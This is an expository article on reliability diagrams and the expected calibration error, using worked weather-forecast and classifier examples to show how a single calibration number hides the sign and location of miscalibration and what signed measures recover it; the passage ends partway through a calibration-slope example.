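# Reliability diagrams and calibration error: what a single number hides about the shape of miscalibration

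## What a reliability diagram shows and how calibration error is computed

A reliability diagram plots the probability a forecaster gave to an event on the horizontal axis and how often the event then happened on the vertical axis. If the two agree, the points lie on the diagonal. Meteorologists used these plots to check rain forecasts, and researchers now use them for any probabilities given by a person or a program, from a patient's chance of survival to the labels a neural network assigns to images. Plots are hard to rank or put in a table, so many studies also report a single number, most often the expected calibration error (ECE), which is the average distance between the points and the diagonal. Because this distance has no sign, the ECE alone does not show whether the forecasts were too high or too low.

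### Calibration

A probability forecast is a number p between 0 and 1 for an event that either happens or does not. The outcome Y is binary: for a forecast of rain tomorrow, Y = 1 if it rains and Y = 0 if it stays dry. No single day can prove a forecast of 80% wrong, since both a wet day and a dry one are compatible with it. A long run of days can. If it rains on about 80 of every 100 days for which the forecaster gave 80%, on about 30 of every 100 for which the forecaster gave 30%, and so on through all the values in use, the forecaster is calibrated. In symbols,

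$$P(Y = 1 \mid \text{prediction} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p.$$

The left-hand side, as a function of p, is the calibration curve. For a calibrated forecaster, the curve is the diagonal. The curve can't be observed directly, so a reliability diagram is an estimate of it from a finite number of past forecasts.

Calibration is separate from discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to cases in which the event happens than to cases in which it does not. A forecaster who announces the long-run frequency of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but does not discriminate at all. *Evaluating model calibration in classification* (Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues, 2019) describes this extreme case as calibrated but quite uninformative.

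### Drawing the diagram

When a forecaster uses only a few round values, such as 0%, 10% and 20%, a reliability diagram is easy to draw by counting how often the event followed forecasts of each value. Statistical models produce values that rarely repeat, so one has to pool forecasts that are close to each other. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020) call this standard procedure "binning and counting" in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*.

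Hallenbeck published a table of 123 rain forecasts in 1920 that is small enough to work through by hand. *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) reprints it. Hallenbeck sorted the forecasts into ranges ten percentage points wide, and merging neighbouring ranges leaves five bins. The table does not give the exact forecasts, so Silva Filho and colleagues treat each one as the midpoint of its original range, so that anything from 20% to 29% counts as 25%.

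The bin from 40% to 59% holds 28 forecasts, of which 15 count as 45% and 13 as 55%, so the mean prediction is 0.496. It rained after 16 of the 28, a frequency of 0.571. The point for this bin is therefore at 0.496 on the horizontal axis and 0.571 on the vertical axis, 0.075 above the diagonal. Repeating these steps for the other bins gives the whole diagram.

| Bin | Forecasts | Mean prediction | Rains | Observed frequency | Distance from diagonal |
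|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–19% | 22 | 0.150 | 4 | 0.182 | 0.032 above |
| 20–39% | 49 | 0.287 | 13 | 0.265 | 0.021 below |
| 40–59% | 28 | 0.496 | 16 | 0.571 | 0.075 above |
| 60–79% | 22 | 0.682 | 17 | 0.773 | 0.091 above |
| 80–100% | 2 | 0.900 | 2 | 1.000 | 0.100 above |

A line through the five points starts a little above the diagonal, dips just under it near 29%, and then rises further and further above it. In every other bin, it rained more often than the forecasts implied.

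Plotting each point at the mean prediction in its bin avoids a distortion in older diagrams, which put the point at the centre of the bin. In the lowest bin here the centre is 0.10, but no forecast was below 10% and the mean is 0.15, so a point at the centre would stand 0.082 above the diagonal instead of 0.032. Silva Filho and colleagues show that the horizontal displacement can reach half the width of a bin. In their example, a forecaster says 0% four times and is wrong once, and says 100% four times and is wrong once. If the diagram has two bins and the points are drawn at the centres, 0.25 and 0.75, both land exactly on the diagonal, although each group of forecasts missed by 25 percentage points.

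A histogram of the predictions usually appears under the diagram, here with bars of 22, 49, 28, 22 and 2. It shows how little evidence some points rest on; the highest point here rests on two days. *Using Verification Metrics alongside the Forecast*, a guide from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), advises users to place less confidence in the curve wherever the histogram has only a few entries. The histogram also shows what meteorologists call sharpness. The UK Met Office's *Reliability and sharpness diagrams* defines a forecast system as sharp if it can give probabilities that differ from the overall frequency of the event. A system whose probabilities always stay near that frequency gives users little information beyond what past weather records contain.

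### From the diagram to one number

In its exact form the ECE is the average of |P(Y = 1 | prediction = p) − p| over all the predictions that a forecaster makes. Since the calibration curve is unknown, analysts put the binned points in its place. Let bin b hold n_b of the N forecasts, with mean prediction p̄_b and observed frequency ȳ_b. Then

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\bar{y}_b - \bar{p}_b\right|.$$

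For the rain table this is (22 × 0.032 + 49 × 0.021 + 28 × 0.075 + 22 × 0.091 + 2 × 0.100) / 123 = 0.049. On average, the forecasts were about five percentage points from the frequencies. Silva Filho and colleagues prefer the name "estimated calibration error" for this quantity, because it comes from a sample and is not a true expectation.

The weights n_b/N come from the histogram, so the ECE cannot be computed from the curve alone. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) describes the ECE as the area between the estimated curve and the diagonal, which is correct only when the predictions are spread evenly along the axis. The predictions in the rain record are not. The unweighted average of the five distances is 0.064, and the ECE is lower because the bin with the largest distance holds only two of the 123 forecasts.

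The squared version replaces each distance by its square:

$$\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left(\bar{y}_b - \bar{p}_b\right)^2.$$

The formula gives 0.0033 for the rain table. Its square root, 0.057, is on the same scale as the probabilities, and it exceeds the ECE because squaring gives more weight to larger misses. The squared version is much older than the ECE. The Brier score, a common overall measure of forecast quality, is the mean squared difference between predictions and outcomes, and Murphy showed in 1973 that it splits into three terms. The formula above is the first term, called reliability in the meteorologists' online handbook *Forecast verification*.

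The maximum calibration error (MCE) keeps only the worst bin:

$$\text{MCE} = \max_b \left|\bar{y}_b - \bar{p}_b\right|.$$

The MCE here is 0.100, and it comes from the bin with two forecasts. If one of those two days had stayed dry, the frequency in that bin would have been 0.5 and the MCE 0.40, while the ECE would have risen only from 0.049 to 0.054. The MCE is useful when poor calibration in a single range of probabilities could do harm, but only if every bin contains many forecasts.

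All the bins in the rain table have equal width. The alternative is equal-count bins, made by sorting the forecasts and dividing them into groups of nearly equal size. With five such bins, each would hold 24 or 25 of the 123 forecasts, and the top bin would contain all 24 forecasts of 60% or more. Their mean prediction is 0.70, and rain followed 19 of them, a frequency of 0.79. The top point no longer depends on just two days, but the diagram now has only one point for everything between 60% and 100%. Lane cites work in which equal-count bins gave less biased estimates of calibration error than equal-width bins. The choice of bins affects the result with either method, and the same rain record in two equal-width bins has an ECE of 0.032.

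### Four directions of error

Suppose a forecaster gives 20% on 100 days and 80% on another 100. The table shows four ways the forecasts could be wrong by ten percentage points.

| Predictions are | Rain after 20% | Rain after 80% | Calibration curve | Correct answers at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too extreme | 30 days | 70 days | Above the diagonal on the left, below it on the right | 140 of 200 |
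| Too moderate | 10 days | 90 days | Below on the left, above on the right | 180 of 200 |
| Too low | 30 days | 90 days | Above throughout | 160 of 200 |
| Too high | 10 days | 70 days | Below throughout | 160 of 200 |

The curve crosses the diagonal when predictions are too extreme (too close to 0 and 1) or too moderate (too far from them). It stays on one side when predictions are too low everywhere or too high everywhere. The ECE is 0.10 in every row.

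Each of these patterns turns up in practice or in textbook examples. ECMWF says the curves in its diagrams are commonly shallower than the diagonal and cross it near the event's long-run frequency, which is the too-extreme pattern. In one of its examples, four-day forecasts of unusually warm weather, the event followed 35% of the 20% forecasts and only 65% of the 90% forecasts, though very few forecasts were that high. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) compared forecasts of solar flares and found the too-high pattern at two of the forecasting centres, whose estimated curves were below the diagonal. The forecasts in the old rain record tend to be too low. Silva Filho and colleagues illustrate the too-moderate pattern with a classifier whose points all sit too close to the middle of the horizontal axis, and which separated the two classes better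 than its probabilities implied.

### Event-probability diagrams and confidence diagrams

The rain diagram is an event-probability diagram, which shows predictions from 0 to 1 for one fixed event. Much of machine learning uses a confidence diagram instead. A classifier picks one answer out of several and attaches a confidence to it, which is the probability that this answer is correct. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) say that 80 of 100 answers with a confidence of 0.8 should be correct. Their diagram has accuracy on the vertical axis, and their ECE is the formula above with accuracy in place of the frequency of the event. With two possible answers, the left half of a confidence diagram is empty because the chosen answer always has a probability of at least 0.5.

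A point above the diagonal means different things in the two diagrams. In a confidence diagram, it means underconfidence, because the answers were right more often than the stated confidence. A point below the diagonal means overconfidence. Guo and colleagues found overconfidence in a 110-layer image classifier, whose average confidence was well above its accuracy, while an older five-layer network stayed close to the diagonal. In an event-probability diagram, a point above the diagonal means only that the probabilities given for the event were too low there. For example, if it rained on 30 of the 100 days on which the forecaster gave a 20% chance of rain, the point for those days lies above the diagonal. Restated as the answer "no rain" with 80% confidence, the same forecasts were right on 70 days, so their point in a confidence diagram lies below the diagonal.

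A confidence diagram can show perfect calibration even when every prediction is too low. In the third row of the table, the answer "no rain" was right on 70 days and the answer "rain" on 90, so the forecaster was right on 160 of 200 days at a confidence of 80%. The point is on the diagonal and the confidence ECE is zero, although every probability of rain was ten points too low. The diagram pools the days when the forecaster thought rain likely with the days when the forecaster thought it unlikely, and their confidence errors have opposite signs and cancel. This example contradicts the claim, made by both Vaicenavicius and colleagues and Silva Filho and colleagues, that calibration of the confidence and calibration of the full prediction are equivalent when there are only two classes.

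ECMWF uses "over-confident" for a curve that is too shallow, meaning that predictions are too extreme, while Lane uses it for a curve below the diagonal, meaning that predictions are too high. It is therefore safer to use "overconfidence" and "underconfidence" only for confidence diagrams.

### Where the diagram and the ECE came from

Hallenbeck's table shows that forecasters compared probabilities with frequencies long before machine learning. Large records became available later. The US National Weather Service has routinely issued rain probabilities to the public since 1965, according to *The Use of Credible Intervals in Temperature Forecasting*. Silva Filho and colleagues trace line plots of such data back to 1963, but the usual reference for the reliability diagram is Murphy and Winkler's *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (1977), which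 concluded from American results that weather forecasters can give reliable probabilities. In the same year, Lichtenstein and colleagues plotted confidence between 0.5 and 1 for questions with two possible answers.

The ECE reached machine learning through *Binary Classifier Calibration* (Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht, 2014) and the same authors' better-known conference paper, *Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning* (2015). Both papers define the ECE and the MCE over ten bins for one fixed event. In 2017, Guo and colleagues used the same name for the error computed on the confidence of the chosen answer, and made it their main measure. A published ECE can therefore refer to either kind of diagram, and a reader has to check which one before interpreting it. The 2017 paper also prompted much more work on calibration. Lane counts roughly ten new metrics a year since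 then, and 82 major ones in all.

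## How different curves produce the same calibration error

An example with two forecast values can show that the ECE does not indicate the direction of miscalibration. An example with four can also show how the error changes when an analyst widens the bins, pools several records or switches to a confidence diagram. Suppose forecasters A, B, C and D work in different towns, and each forecasts a 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% chance of rain equally often. Their records are long enough that random variation in the frequencies below is negligible.

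| Forecaster | Rain after 20% | Rain after 40% | Rain after 60% | Rain after 80% | Predictions are |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 50% | 50% | 70% | Too extreme |
| B | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Too low |
| C | 10% | 30% | 70% | 90% | Too moderate |
| D | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | Too high |

All sixteen frequencies are ten percentage points away from the forecast, so the ECE is (0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1) / 4 = 0.1 for every forecaster. The maximum error is also 0.1, and the mean squared distance, which is the reliability term of the Brier score, is 0.01. A and C cannot be distinguished by these three numbers alone, although they need opposite corrections at every value. For example, a 20% forecast should have been 30% for A and 10% for C.

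### How the sign and the location disappear

Let f(p) be the frequency of rain after a forecast of p, and let e(p) = p − f(p) be the error at p, which is positive when the forecast is too high. From 20% to 80%, A's errors are −0.1, −0.1, +0.1 and +0.1, and C's are the same with the signs reversed. B's errors are all −0.1 and D's are all +0.1. The ECE uses |e(p)| and the reliability term uses e(p)², and neither changes when −0.1 becomes +0.1. Each of the four errors could have either sign, so sixteen curves, including A to D, share these scores.

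Averages of absolute or squared errors do not indicate the direction of the errors. The handbook *Forecast verification* gives this caution about the mean absolute error and the root mean square error of temperature forecasts. *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) criticizes the usual calibration metrics for treating overconfident and underconfident predictions equally.

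Anyone who has estimated ECE well has mostly worked out which side of the diagonal the predictions lie on, but the published number omits this. Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, estimate calibration error by fitting a correction to the predictions and measuring how much it helps on held-out data. They prove that, for the absolute error, the correction has to move each prediction in the right direction, but the size of the move doesn't matter. They also tested the method on predictions from real classifiers, with outcomes simulated so that the true error was known. With two classes, the median estimate was 84% of the true absolute error but only 37% of the true squared error, for which the size of the move also matters.

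ECE averages the error over all forecasts, so it doesn't show which forecasts are wrong. A fifth forecaster might be exactly right at 40%, 60% and 80%, but see rain after 60% of their 20% forecasts. An error of 40 points on a quarter of the forecasts again gives an ECE of 0.1. A sixth forecaster, whose only fault is that it rains after just 40% of their 80% forecasts, also has an ECE of 0.1. People who relied on the fifth forecaster would often be caught in the rain without an umbrella, while those who relied on the sixth would cancel picnics on dry days.

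The weights also affect the ECE. If the fifth forecaster said 20% on half of all days instead of a quarter, the curve would stay the same but the ECE would double to 0.2.

One might hope that a different exponent would separate the four original forecasters. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, give the general form of the error, which with exponent k is

$$\left(\text{average of } |e(p)|^k\right)^{1/k}, \qquad k \ge 1.$$

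With k = 1 this is the ECE, with k = 2 it is the square root of the reliability term, and as k grows it approaches the maximum error. For A to D it equals 0.1 at every k, because every |e(p)| is 0.1. A higher k separates the fifth and sixth forecasters from these four, since their value rises to 0.2 at k = 2 and their maximum error is 0.4. But the two still tie with each other at every k. Raising k gives large errors more weight, but the result still doesn't depend on the errors' signs or where they occur.

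### Equal calibration and unequal Brier scores

The full Brier scores of the four forecasters do differ. They are 0.24 for A, 0.20 for B, 0.16 for C and 0.20 for D. It would be easy to conclude that C is better calibrated than A, but the calibration term is 0.01 for both. At a forecast of p, the expected squared difference between forecast and outcome is

$$e(p)^2 + f(p)\,\bigl(1 - f(p)\bigr).$$

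The term after the plus sign is the variance of an outcome that happens with frequency f(p). It peaks at 0.25 when the frequency is one half and shrinks towards zero as the frequency approaches 0 or 1. It averages 0.23 for A, whose frequencies stay between 30% and 70%, and 0.15 for C, whose frequencies run from 10% to 90%.

Murphy's three-term split expresses the Brier score as reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty. Resolution is the variance of f(p), the frequency of rain on days with forecast p, around the overall frequency of rain. Uncertainty is the Brier score of a forecaster who gives that overall frequency every day.

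| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall frequency of rain | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Reliability | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Resolution | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Uncertainty | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

C is ahead because C's forecasts separate wet days from dry ones more sharply. If all four forecasters announced the true frequencies instead, each Brier score would fall by 0.01 and their order would not change.

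B and D, by contrast, tie because they are mirror images. If B's rain forecasts are restated as forecasts of a dry day, they become 80%, 60%, 40% and 20%, and the matching frequencies of dry days are 70%, 50%, 30% and 10%, the same as D's record. A score that treats rain and no rain alike must give B and D the same value. The Brier score is therefore no better than the ECE at distinguishing a forecaster who is always too low from a mirror image who is always too high.

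The Brier score splits usefully into reliability, resolution and uncertainty here because the forecasters repeat the same four values. Lane points out that if every prediction is different, resolution and uncertainty cancel and the reliability term equals the whole Brier score. If a program outputs long decimals, an analyst has to bin its predictions before the three terms are informative.

### The same forecasters in a confidence diagram

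An event probability p becomes a confidence of p in "rain" if p is at least 0.5, and a confidence of 1 − p in "no rain" otherwise. Forecasts of 20% and 80% therefore both have a confidence of 80%, and forecasts of 40% and 60% both have a confidence of 60%. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Forecaster | "No rain" at 60% | "Rain" at 60% | Both at 60% | "No rain" at 80% | "Rain" at 80% | Both at 80% | Confidence ECE |
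|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 50 | 50 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 0.10 |
| B | 50 | 70 | 60 | 70 | 90 | 80 | 0 |
| C | 70 | 70 | 70 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 0.10 |
| D | 70 | 50 | 60 | 90 | 70 | 80 | 0 |

A's curve is now entirely below the diagonal, which indicates overconfidence, and C's is entirely above it. B and D appear perfectly calibrated because their errors on "rain" and "no rain" answers cancel, as in the earlier example with two forecast values.

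The confidence ECE can equal the event-probability ECE or fall below it, but it can't exceed it. Take all answers with confidence q. A share w of them are "rain" answers, which come from forecasts of q and have a confidence minus accuracy of e(q). The rest are "no rain" answers, which come from forecasts of 1 − q. Their confidence minus accuracy is −e(1 − q), because reversing the event reverses the sign of the error. The pooled error at confidence q therefore satisfies

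$$\bigl|\,w\,e(q) - (1-w)\,e(1-q)\,\bigr| \;\le\; w\,|e(q)| + (1-w)\,|e(1-q)|.$$

Averaging the left side over all confidences gives the confidence ECE, and averaging the right side gives the event-probability ECE. The two sides are equal when e(q) and e(1 − q) have opposite signs, as they do for A and C. When the signs agree, as they do for B and D, the two errors at least partly cancel on the left side.

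How much the errors cancel depends on w. The pooled errors of B and D are exactly zero only because B and D use low and high forecasts equally often. If three quarters of the answers at each confidence were "no rain", as is more typical of a dry climate or a rare disease, B's pooled error would be +0.05 and D's −0.05. B would then look mildly overconfident and D mildly underconfident, although neither has the crossing curve usually associated with those terms.

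Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions*, prove the inequality for any number of classes. They compare the confidence ECE with a stricter version, the top-label ECE, which calculates the error separately for each answer before averaging. With two classes, the answer and its confidence together determine p, so the top-label ECE is the event-probability ECE. Their proof uses a case of Jensen's inequality, that the absolute value of an average is never larger than the average of the absolute values.

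In Gupta and Ramdas's example, a program diagnoses half of all patients with disease 1 and the other half with disease 2, always with a confidence of 0.6. The diagnosis is right for 20% of the first half and 100% of the second. Overall accuracy is 60%, so the confidence ECE is zero, while the top-label ECE is 0.4. They argue that a patient told of a 60% chance of disease 1 wants to know how often people with that same diagnosis have disease 1, and has no use for the average accuracy of all diagnoses made with 60% confidence. This seems right to me, given what a forecast is for, and it applies equally to someone who hears "no rain, 80%" from forecaster B.

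The same thing happens with real classifiers, in a milder form. Gupta and Ramdas examined ResNet-50, an image classifier, on a standard set of pictures in ten classes. Among answers with a confidence between 0.5 and 0.6, average confidence was 0.545 and accuracy was almost the same, so the point was nearly on the diagonal. Yet in that bin the classifier was right only about 20% of the time when it chose one class and about 90% of the time when it chose another. Across four networks, the top-label ECE was often two to three times the confidence ECE. Some of that ratio is probably noise, because nearly 92% of the images had a confidence above 0.9, which left few in the lower bins and even fewer for each class. In the top bin, where the data are plentiful, the overall error was about 0.01 and the error for one class was about 0.05.

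### Opposite errors inside one bin

Errors can also cancel within an event-probability diagram if the bins are wide enough to contain errors of both signs. Suppose the forecasts of A to D are sorted into three equal-width bins, so that 40% and 60% fall together in the middle. A's middle bin then has zero error, because its mean prediction and frequency are both 50%. The two outer bins still have errors of 0.1 but contain only half of the forecasts, so A's ECE falls from 0.10 to 0.05. C's also falls to 0.05. B and D stay at 0.10 because each has errors of only one sign. With a single bin, A and C would both have an ECE of zero.

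Kumar and colleagues prove, again by Jensen's inequality, that the binned calibration error can never exceed the true error. They also show that for any set of bins and any continuous, one-to-one model, there is some distribution of cases for which the binned error is zero and the true error is at least 0.49. In their example, the model's predictions are far too low for half of the cases in a bin and far too high for the other half. Nobody would expect a real calibration curve to jump about like that, so the example mainly shows the limit of what binning can guarantee. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) notes that with fixed bins the understatement can remain even when there are enough data to make sampling error vanish.

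Kumar and colleagues tested whether this matters in practice by measuring the calibration error of a recalibrated image classifier on 25,000 images, using different numbers of bins. With 15 bins the error was about 0.02, and with finer bins it was at least twice as high. Finer bins also make the estimate noisier, and noise pushes an uncorrected estimate upwards, so part of the increase may come from noise rather than from errors that had cancelled out within the wider bins.

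*Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (2019) gives a more direct example, from the top bin of a classifier's confidence diagram. Between 0.9 and 1.0 the average error was only 2.15 percentage points. Most of those predictions were above 0.98, where the error was small, and they outweighed a large error between 0.90 and 0.96. Errors of different signs also occurred within the same bin. The maximum calibration error does not reveal these differences, because it averages within each bin before selecting the worst one.

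When all the errors have the same sign, the ECE equals the difference between mean confidence and accuracy, whatever bins are used. *Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor* (2026) tested Laya, a model that attaches a confidence to each of its decisions, and found every occupied bin above the diagonal. Mean confidence was 0.553 and accuracy was 0.767, and the ECE was 0.214 with 10, 15 or 20 equal-width bins and with equal-count bins. An ECE that stays the same under several binnings therefore suggests that the curve lies on one side of the diagonal, though it does not show which side.

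This makes comparisons between models risky. In the three-bin diagram, A appears twice as well calibrated as B only because A's errors happen to have opposite signs where the bins are wide. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) raises the same worry about methods said to improve calibration. It is hard to judge from the ECE alone whether the model has improved or more of its errors now cancel.

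### Opposite errors in two groups

Finer bins cannot separate opposite errors that occur at the same forecast value. Suppose a weather office pools equal numbers of forecasts from B and D. When the forecast was 20%, it rained on 30% of days in B's town and 10% of days in D's, or 20% overall. The errors also cancel at 40%, 60% and 80%. The pooled curve therefore lies on the diagonal and the ECE is zero, although every forecast in both towns was ten points off. Pooling A and C gives the same result.

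The pooled forecasts are calibrated for someone who hears "20%" without knowing the town, but not for a resident of either town. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) generalizes this by treating calibration as relative to the information that the forecast retains. It splits the expected Brier score into a calibration term, a grouping term and a remainder that no forecast based on the same information could avoid. The grouping term is the average squared difference between how often the event occurs after a given forecast and how often it occurs for each kind of case that received that forecast.

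The pooled record of B and D has a Brier score of 0.20, the same as each forecaster alone, and the remainder is still 0.19. The other 0.01 has moved from the calibration term to the grouping term, which a calibration curve does not show. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado give a more extreme example, a constant forecast of 50% for two equally large groups in which the event happens 90% and 10% of the time. The forecast is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score of 0.25 consists of 0.16 from grouping and 0.09 that is unavoidable. Recalibration cannot reduce the grouping term, because a rule that uses only the original forecast must give both groups the same new one.

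*Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026), another study of Laya, reports a smaller version of this. Over all the test items, mean confidence exceeded accuracy by only 0.027. But the model was underconfident on some types of decision and overconfident on others, and a single type contributed as much as +0.057 to the total. In one type with 270 items, 240 had a confidence above 0.8, and among those confidence exceeded accuracy by 0.23, so a user who accepted only high-confidence answers would still have encountered the error.

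Pooling gives steadier estimates because the sample is larger. *Forecast verification* recommends splitting a mixed record by season, region or intensity of the weather, provided each part still contains enough cases to be trustworthy. But there are endless ways to split a record, so finding no calibration error in the groups checked does not rule out opposite errors in other groups.

### The case against a single number, and the reply

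Meteorologists objected to single-number summaries long before the ECE existed. Murphy and Winkler (1992), in *Diagnostic verification of probability forecasts*, observed that the evaluation of probability forecasts traditionally consisted largely of computing a few overall measures. They proposed to start instead from the joint distribution of forecasts and outcomes, that is, from how often each combination of forecast and outcome occurs. Wilks, in *An Extension of the Reliability Diagram for 3-Category Probability Forecasts*, writes it as a product:

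$$P(\text{forecast}, \text{outcome}) = P(\text{outcome} \mid \text{forecast}) \times P(\text{forecast}).$$

For a yes-or-no event, the joint distribution of forecasts and outcomes is the product of the calibration curve and the histogram, so a reliability diagram that includes its histogram contains all of it. Describing a forecaster who uses four values takes seven numbers, namely four event frequencies and three shares of use, since the fourth share follows from the others. With the eleven values from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, it takes 21. Even if the histogram is known, as it is for A to D, an ECE of 0.1 is a single condition on four frequencies, and infinitely many curves satisfy it.

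Wilks gives an example of why the lost detail can matter. In 413,773 US temperature forecasts for six to ten days ahead, the most common forecast gave a chance of one third each to below-normal, near-normal and above-normal temperatures. After that forecast, temperatures were below normal only about 25% of the time. Wilks connects this with the warming climate, since the 30-year averages that define "normal" lag behind the warming and the forecasts did not fully account for it. But when the forecasters gave below-normal temperatures a high probability, that probability tended to be too low. An average absolute error would have combined the consistent bias with this underconfidence, although the two need different corrections.

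A single number is useful because people often have to choose between forecasters, and curves have no natural order. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery say that comparing and ranking competing forecasting methods is often critical. If one model is better at low probabilities and another at high ones, somebody has to decide how to weigh the two, which amounts to choosing a single number. This is a good argument for using a single number, but not for the ECE in particular. The ECE ranks A to D equally when it uses four bins and puts A and C ahead when it uses three, while the confidence ECE puts B and D ahead. Published comparisons have the same weakness. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (2025) reports that, in earlier experiments, changing only the number of bins could reverse the relation between calibration error and predictive performance. The alternative errors it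 proposes gave a much more stable ranking.

Even when the true curves are known, ranking forecasters by calibration error alone also favours an uninformative forecaster who always announces the long-run frequency. In A's town that frequency is 50%, so a forecaster who always said 50% would have an ECE of zero and rank above A. A has the better Brier score, 0.24 against 0.25. The Brier score is the better measure for choosing a forecaster, but A's forecasts would still need correcting, which requires knowing that they are too extreme.

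## Numbers and plots that keep the direction of the error

The signed gap is the average of the errors with their signs kept, rather than of their absolute values. It equals the mean prediction minus the overall frequency of the event. All four forecasters give a 50% chance of rain on average. It rains on 50% of days for A and C, 60% for B and 40% for D, so the signed gaps from A to D are 0, −0.1, 0 and +0.1. The signs show that B's forecasts are too low on average and D's are too high. But A and C both have a gap of 0, as a perfectly calibrated forecaster would, so the signed gap can't distinguish between them.

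### How one-sided the error is

The signed gap is more useful beside the ECE than alone. Let H be what the forecasts that are too high contribute to the ECE, and let L be what the forecasts that are too low contribute. Then

$$\text{signed gap} = H - L, \qquad \text{ECE} = H + L.$$

Neither H nor L can be negative, so the size of the signed gap never exceeds the ECE. It equals the ECE only if H or L is zero, meaning the calibration curve never crosses the diagonal. The size of the gap divided by the ECE therefore measures how one-sided the error is. This ratio is 0 for A and C and 1 for B and D.

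Hallenbeck's rain record falls in between. The 123 forecasts add up to about 48 expected days of rain, and it rained on 52, so the signed gap is −0.032. The ECE with five bins is 0.049, which gives a ratio of 0.65. Solving the two equations for L shows that about 83% of the calibration error comes from forecasts that were too low.

Unlike the signed gap, the ratio depends on the bins. With a single bin, the ECE equals the size of the gap, so the ratio is always 1. With narrow bins and few forecasts, chance scatters the points to both sides of the diagonal and lowers the ratio, even for a forecaster like B. A ratio near 1 is therefore convincing when the bins are narrow, but a low ratio may only mean that there are too few forecasts.

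The signed gap has several names. *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* traces the "expected signed calibration error" to Verhaeghe and colleagues, who used it for programs that detect atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Lane gives the same formula for the "miscalibration score" introduced in *Two Sides of Miscalibration* (2023). The formula subtracts the prediction from the observed frequency, so a positive value means predictions are too low. *An Entropic Metric* recommends reporting this number with the ECE, since a value near zero can come from good calibration or from errors that cancel.

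### Overconfident and underconfident parts

Researchers who test language models usually compute the gap on a confidence diagram. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a measure from psychology, defining overconfidence as mean confidence minus accuracy. A's answers have a mean confidence of 70% and are right 60% of the time, so A's gap is +0.1. The gap is −0.1 for C and zero for B and D. This gap distinguishes A from C but misses the errors of B and D, while the signed gap for the event distinguishes B from D but misses the errors of A and C.

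The gap for the event adds the errors of forecasts below 50% to those of forecasts above 50%. The gap for confidence subtracts the errors below 50% from those above, because a low forecast restated as "no rain" has an error of the opposite sign. Together, the two gaps give the average error in each half of the diagram, which is enough to identify all four forecasters. The gap for the event requires one fixed event, such as rain or the answer "yes". If every question has its own list of possible answers, only the gap for confidence is available.

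Berta and colleagues go a step further and split the ECE itself. Let s(p) be +1 for forecasts above 50% and −1 for those below. Then

$$\text{overconfident part} = \text{average of } \max\bigl(0,\; s(p)\,e(p)\bigr),$$
$$\text{underconfident part} = \text{average of } \max\bigl(0,\; -s(p)\,e(p)\bigr).$$

The first part covers errors where the outcome the forecast favours happens less often than the forecast implies, and the second covers the rest. Their sum is the ECE for the event, provided no forecast is exactly 50%, and their difference is mean confidence minus accuracy. Berta and colleagues estimate both parts with the same fitted correction they use for the total. On held-out data, they average the signed difference between prediction and outcome, separately for forecasts that the correction makes less confident and those it makes more confident. In their simulated examples, the estimated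 total was slightly below the true error.

The parts are 0.1 and 0 for A, 0 and 0.1 for C, and 0.05 and 0.05 for both B and D. B is too sure of dry days (overconfidence) and not sure enough of wet ones (underconfidence). The split improves on the gap for confidence, which is zero for B, as it would be for a perfect forecaster. But Berta and colleagues present the total and its two parts as a diagnosis of the direction of the error, and that diagnosis is incomplete for B and D. Each appears to have a mixture of two faults, although it makes the same mistake at every forecast. The split therefore has to be reported together with the signed gap for the event.

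### Calibration intercept and slope

Cox proposed a pair of numbers in 1958 that summarizes the whole curve. It uses log-odds, written logit(p), which are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). They are zero at 50%, negative below it and positive above it, and they have no upper or lower limit. The forecasts 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% have log-odds of −1.386, −0.405, +0.405 and +1.386. Cox's regression assumes that the log-odds of the true frequency are a straight-line function of the log-odds of the forecast:

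$$\text{logit}\, f(p) = \alpha + \beta\,\text{logit}(p).$$

For a calibrated forecaster, the intercept α is 0 and the slope β is 1. Changing α moves all the log-odds up or down by the same amount, and changing β stretches or squeezes them around zero.

Analysts fit the line by maximum likelihood, which chooses the values that make the observed outcomes most probable. Setting the derivatives to zero gives two conditions on the fitted probabilities q. The average of q must equal the frequency of the event, and the average difference between the frequency and q must also be zero when each forecast is weighted by its log-odds. A's errors are symmetric around 50%, so α is 0, and the second condition reduces to

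$$0.405\,\bigl(0.5 - q_{60}\bigr) + 1.386\,\bigl(0.7 - q_{80}\bigr) = 0,$$

where q₆₀ and q₈₀ are the fitted chances of rain after forecasts of 60% and 80%. The solution is β = 0.56, with fitted chances of 55.6% and 68.4%. A's log-odds should have been only a little over half as far from zero as they were.

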